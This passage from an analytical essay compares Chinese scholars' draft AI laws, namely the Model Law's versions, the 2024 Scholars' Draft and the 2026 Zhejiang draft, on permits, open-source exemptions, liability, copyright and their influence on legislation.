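Version 2.0 gives much more attention to open-source models, which developers publish for others to use and modify. Chen had criticized the first draft for treating them like any other model, even though their developers may not have the money for continuing compliance work. He also considered them important for spreading knowledge and for competing with companies that keep their best models private. Under certain conditions, version 2.0 would reduce or remove the liability of those who provide free, open-source AI. It also calls for special compliance guidelines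 and encourages the government to buy open-source products.

These changes would largely answer Chen's criticism, but they create a new risk, because a developer that has published a powerful model can't easily recall it or control how others change it. In Zhou Hui's account, open-source models aren't exempt from the negative list, so the office could still require a permit for the most dangerous ones. That seems better than exempting all free models, provided the office could identify the dangerous ones before their release.

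Other additions in version 2.0 were meant to help the industry. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reports new provisions on training data, ownership of AI-generated work and infringement. According to Zhou Hui, the draft would allow some use of copyrighted material for training and reduce certain duties of foundation model developers to protect personal information. It would also offer tax credits for spending on AI safety and let cities designated as special AI zones make more of their own rules. Wang and colleagues, all five of whom are among the named creators of version 3.0, describe the changes as a turn towards incentives for innovation.

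The team released version 3.0 at a legal forum on 29 March 2025 (Yang Xingfang, *Legal Daily*, 2025). It added ethics checks throughout an AI system's life and a procedure for reviewing whether policies still suit the technology. Licensing and registration still depend on a negative list, according to the summary of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The summary also lists protections for whistleblowers, rights for users, and tax incentives and other support for smaller companies.

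The drafters also became more lenient on liability. Under version 1.0, a developer or provider that failed in its duties and whose AI harmed someone's personal rights would have to pay compensation unless it could prove it wasn't at fault (Article 66). Version 2.0 added protection for companies that had taken proper care. Version 3.0 includes a "safe harbor" for generative AI, which shields providers from liability if they meet set conditions.

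MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes an updated academic proposal whose date and contents match version 3.0. It reports a stronger safe harbor for providers whose services infringe others' rights, and clearer rules on using copyrighted works to train open-source foundation models. A safe harbor makes sense where a provider can't foresee everything users will ask a model to produce. But it makes the people harmed by mistakes bear some of the loss, so its fairness depends on how much a provider must do to qualify.

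## How do the other drafts differ from the Model Law?

Two other groups have published complete draft AI laws, and both drafts classify AI differently from the Model Law. The Scholars' Draft of March 2024 would create no new permit but put heavier duties on "critical AI". The Zhejiang draft of September 2026 would set controls according to the task an AI system performs and how well it suits that task.

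### The Scholars' Draft and critical AI

Seven experts released the Scholars' Draft in Beijing on 16 March 2024, days after the European Parliament adopted the EU's AI Act. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, was one of the group's leaders. Five of the others also work at universities. The seventh, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

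The English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), has 96 articles. Article 1 puts innovation first among the law's aims, and a chapter on support such as computing power, data and tax credits comes well before the chapter on developers' duties. Cheng told Global Times that the Chinese draft regulated only critical AI, while the EU had chosen comprehensive and strict regulation.

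Every provider would still have to assess its product's risks before launch, repeat the assessment after significant changes and keep the records for at least three years (Article 42). Providers could do the assessments themselves and wouldn't have to send the results to a regulator.

Article 50 defines critical AI as:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as the systems that run power grids
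- AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models that are large enough, judged by their computing power, their number of parameters and how widely people use them
- other cases that laws and administrative regulations specify

These categories give companies more guidance than the Model Law's negative list, whose contents depend on a later decision by the regulator. But the threshold for foundation models has no numbers. If a model has to meet all three measures, a very powerful unreleased model might not qualify as a foundation model under the threshold, because hardly anyone uses it.

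A provider of critical AI would have to register within seven working days of receiving notice that its product qualifies (Article 53). The authority would then have 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material. Developers and providers would need a security team and a named person in charge (Article 52). They would have to assess risks at least once a year and report to the regulator (Article 54), and warn users of any risks they found (Article 55). After an incident, they would have to activate an emergency plan immediately and report promptly (Article 56). Regulators could test critical AI at random and commission outside audits (Article 62).

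The draft sets no deadline for identifying critical AI, so a product could be on sale for months before its provider had to register it. The draft also gives companies no specific way to contest a decision that their AI is critical.

Article 77 adds duties for developers of "general AI", which the draft defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in several fields. Many current chatbots would arguably fit this definition. Developers of general AI would have to use "value alignment", which means training a model to act in line with human values, and report regular safety assessments to the regulator. The article is one of the draft's few provisions on how a model itself behaves, but it doesn't specify what a developer must do if an assessment finds problems.

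### Permits, copyright and liability in the Scholars' Draft

Under Article 49, companies need a license only where a law or administrative regulation requires one. The draft mentions licenses for medical services and self-driving vehicles but creates no general AI permit. The State Council could still add one by administrative regulation, without amending the AI law.

Regulators would have no AI permit to withdraw, so they would rely on other penalties. They would start with a warning and an order to correct the problem. If the company refused, they could fine it up to 1 million yuan (Article 82). In serious cases, the maximum fine would be 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Regulators could also suspend the business and ask other authorities to revoke its permits or its business license, which would shut down far more than one AI product. Under Article 93, they could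 reduce or waive penalties for companies that had an effective compliance system and cooperated.

Article 24 would let developers train on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differs from the material's original purpose, doesn't affect its normal use and doesn't unreasonably harm the owner. Whether this allows training "in most cases", as the translators' introduction says, depends on how courts read the conditions. An illustrator, for example, could argue that a model producing similar pictures takes away the normal market for the work. Developers would also have to mark their sources conspicuously, which is hard for a model trained on much of the internet.

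Liability would depend on whether the AI is critical. A provider of ordinary AI would pay for harm if it had failed to meet its duties under the law, while a provider of critical AI would pay unless it could prove it wasn't at fault (Article 85). This would help people harmed by critical AI, because the provider usually holds the logs and test results that could prove negligence.

Companies that build products on someone else's foundation model would be liable for those products themselves. The foundation model's provider would share liability only if it knew, or should have known, about illegal activity and failed to act (Article 90). Providers of open-source models would be exempt from this shared liability.

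Article 95 goes much further and excludes personal and family use, AI research, and "free and open-source AI" from the whole law. The draft defines neither research nor open source. Since the law covers "development", a company training a commercial model probably could not call that work research, but the boundary would be hard to draw in a company laboratory that does both research and commercial development.

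### The Zhejiang draft

Four institutes, three of them at Zhejiang University, released their draft in Hangzhou on 24 September 2026. This account relies on press reports, which describe the draft's main ideas but quote few of its provisions. The most detailed report is a Red Star News (2026) interview with Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's Digital Rule of Law Institute. The team spent almost six months on the text and cut it from 174 articles to 99. It visited more than 20 AI companies in Hangzhou as well as leading internet companies, and exchanged views with ministries.

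Sun argues that the danger of AI comes less from how powerful a machine is than from a mismatch between the machine and its work. The draft therefore rates three things:

| What the draft rates | Levels | Examples of what counts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Four, from assisting a person to acting autonomously | Access to tools, ability to run continuously, power to change its surroundings |
| Cognitive maturity | Four, from basic to "highly controlled" | Accuracy, ability to spot unusual inputs, whether people can take over |
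| Task | Three, from low to high impact | Severity of possible harm, number of people affected, whether they can undo it |

Tasks that affect areas such as health, personal freedom, employment, court decisions or public safety are presumed to be high-impact. Some uses of AI would be banned at every level, but the interview doesn't list them.

Sun gives the example of software that reads medical scans, which can go through many images quickly but is poorly suited to handling the most difficult cases alone. If a system performed badly, he would move it to simpler work instead of scrapping it. An assessment would apply to a particular version, use and setting, and would have to be redone when any of these changed.

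It isn't clear whether the draft requires permits. Sun describes "graded entry", with different thresholds for different levels, and warns against treating it as a one-off entrance exam. Entry to the highest level could require official approval, a filing or a self-assessment by the company, which would have very different effects.

The draft is meant to lighten procedures. Scholars interviewed by Caixin (October 2026) said it responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on smaller firms, though Caixin's opening summary doesn't explain how. Sun's theory supports lighter procedures, because a capable system doing harmless work shouldn't need the same checks as one making medical decisions.

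It is doubtful that small firms would save work. The three scales produce 48 possible combinations, and a company selling one model to a school, a bank and a clinic might need three assessments. Sun acknowledges that the team still has to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how the results should affect liability. Until someone settles these points, a company could find a simple filing easier.

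Caixin also reports that the draft addresses training on artists' work without permission, responsibility for a language model's wrong answers, and how victims of AI face-swapping can gather evidence and defend their rights. The press accounts don't include its rules on these points, but related texts give some idea of the options.

On training data, the draft closest to the Model Law is a regulation from Hangzhou's planning agency. It would moderately widen the fair use of copyrighted training data while protecting owners' rights, according to the Daily Business News (2026), a Hangzhou newspaper. The Zhejiang team did research for two local regulations, apparently including this one, while working on its own proposal. A city can't change national copyright law, so such a provision would have more effect in a national statute.

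The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 already gives judges some guidance on wrong AI answers and face-swapping. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told CCTV News (2026) that AI companies are liable only if they are at fault, and that anyone creating a digital likeness of a real person needs that person's authorization. Courts can also order a company or user to stop before a lawsuit ends. A new law could therefore add most for face-swap victims by making evidence easier to obtain.

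### The three drafts compared

The Model Law column uses version 1.0 unless it names a later one.

| | Model Law | Scholars' Draft | Zhejiang draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers strict control? | Being on the negative list | Meeting the definition of critical AI | High-impact tasks and a poor match between system and task |
| Permit before development? | Yes, if listed | No new permit | Not reported |
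| Permit before release? | Yes, if listed | Only where another law or regulation requires it | "Graded entry", form not reported |
| Who supervises? | A new National AI Office | Existing departments, under a coordination mechanism | Not reported |
| Who is liable? | Developers and providers that breach their duties, unless they prove they weren't at fault; later versions add safe harbors | Providers that breach their duties; for critical AI, providers that can't prove they weren't at fault | Not reported in detail |
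| What is exempt? | From version 2.0, research on unlisted AI needs no filing, and some free open-source AI has less liability | Personal use, research, and free and open-source AI | Not reported |

The drafts differ most in how they treat powerful general models with open weights. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and change it.

If the model were on the Model Law's negative list, its developer would need a permit before training it and permission that covered its release. If it weren't, the developer could publish first and file within 10 working days. The developer would still have the duties of a foundation model developer, including a duty to stop serving companies that seriously break the law. But it couldn't do much about companies running their own copies, and suspending its permit wouldn't retrieve those copies. The permit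 would be useful mainly before release, and only if the office had listed the model in time.

The Scholars' Draft would not apply to a free model that counts as open source under Article 95, even if the model was large enough to be critical AI. Its developer could skip the risk assessment, the registration and the duties for general AI. A company that built a paid medical service on the model would still be covered, since its own product wouldn't be free.

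This exemption makes sense for a student sharing a small model, but it is much harder to defend for the most powerful models, because no one can control them after publication. It would also cover a lot, because so many people download Chinese models. Limiting the exemption to models below the critical AI threshold could fix this.

A developer might claim the exemption for a model that isn't fully open. Some developers publish a model's weights but keep the training data secret or restrict commercial use. If a court decided that such a model wasn't "free and open-source", it could be classed as critical AI, and its developer would have to meet every duty described above.

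The Zhejiang draft's method works poorly for published general models because it assesses a system for a particular use, and someone who publishes a general model doesn't know what others will use it for. A hospital could assess the model for diagnosis, and a bank could assess it for lending, but someone who downloaded it to commit fraud presumably wouldn't assess it at all. Unless the draft has separate rules for general models, it would mostly regulate the organizations that deploy them.

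### Is the Model Law centralized and the Scholars' Draft flexible?

Wang and colleagues describe the Model Law as centralized and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft as flexible and tiered. All five later appeared among the creators of version 3.0 of the Model Law, so they had a stake in the comparison. But they don't seem to have favored the Model Law, since they call the Scholars' Draft "agile" and praise its support for innovation.

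The Model Law would centralize the main powers over AI in one new office, while the Scholars' Draft would leave supervision with existing departments and add a body to coordinate them (Articles 58 and 59). The second arrangement may be easier for ministries to accept because none would have to give up its powers, but it could also preserve the overlapping authority that the Model Law is meant to end.

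The Model Law is only partly "precautionary". It requires approval only for listed AI, whereas the paper contrasts the Scholars' Draft with "requiring pre-approval for all AI technologies". For ordinary products, both drafts would have companies check for risks themselves before launch.

The Model Law and the Scholars' Draft both sort AI into tiers. The Model Law has two levels, listed and unlisted, and the Scholars' Draft has two main ones, critical and ordinary, with extra rules for fields such as medicine and news. In both, whether AI needs closer control depends partly on its importance to the economy and the harm it could do. The Scholars' Draft covers more kinds of harm, though it is supposedly the lighter of the two. Its Article 61 considers any harm the AI may cause, whereas the Model Law's test concentrates on sabotage and misuse.

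Its penalties aren't lighter either, with a maximum fine of 5% of turnover compared with the Model Law's 4%. Wang and colleagues are also slightly wrong to write that developers of critical AI must prove they weren't at fault to avoid liability, because Article 85 puts that burden on providers. A developer that only supplied the model to another company would not automatically bear it.

For the most dangerous AI, the Model Law would let officials stop a project before it starts, while the Scholars' Draft mostly gives them powers over products that companies have already launched. The second approach burdens developers less when officials overestimate a risk, but it can fail badly when an early mistake can't be reversed.

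### How far do scholars' drafts shape laws?

Scholars take part in Chinese lawmaking, but it is difficult to show that their drafts determine what a law contains. Global Times reported that scholars usually produce two or three drafts before an important law passes, and that everyone in the Scholars' Draft group had legislative experience. It gave no examples of laws that had adopted provisions from a scholars' draft.

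Wang and colleagues write that experts "substantially shaped" the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, citing an interview with the legal scholar Zhou Hanhua about its history. This seems to conflict with Graham Webster's account in DigiChina's forum, where he says that little of the 2005 scholars' draft is visible in the final law. They could both be right if scholars kept the subject under discussion and advised officials for years, while the officials wrote a largely different text.

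The AI drafts have probably had some influence of this kind. When Yang and colleagues published their essays in 2024, the journal's editors wrote that speeding up AI legislation had become the mainstream academic view, although the law's aims, structure and rules remained in dispute. The contributors included people who had worked on the Model Law and people who had worked on the Scholars' Draft. But a year later the State Council removed the AI law from its list of bills, so agreement among scholars evidently wasn't enough to speed it up.

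Similar provisions are also weak evidence that one text influenced another. According to Shen, the Supreme People's Court's opinion protects open-source developers from liability because they provide their work free and can't control what others do with it. The Scholars' Draft and version 2.0 of the Model Law had both proposed protections for open source two years earlier. The judges may have drawn on these drafts, or they may have independently reached the same answer to a well-known problem.

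Stronger evidence of influence would be an official text that adopted a distinctive feature of one of the drafts, such as the Model Law's negative list or Zhejiang's three scales. The Zhejiang team may be able to influence local law more easily through its research for Hangzhou. But the city's planning agency wrote the AI industry regulation, and although the two projects ran at the same time, that doesn't show which one influenced the other.
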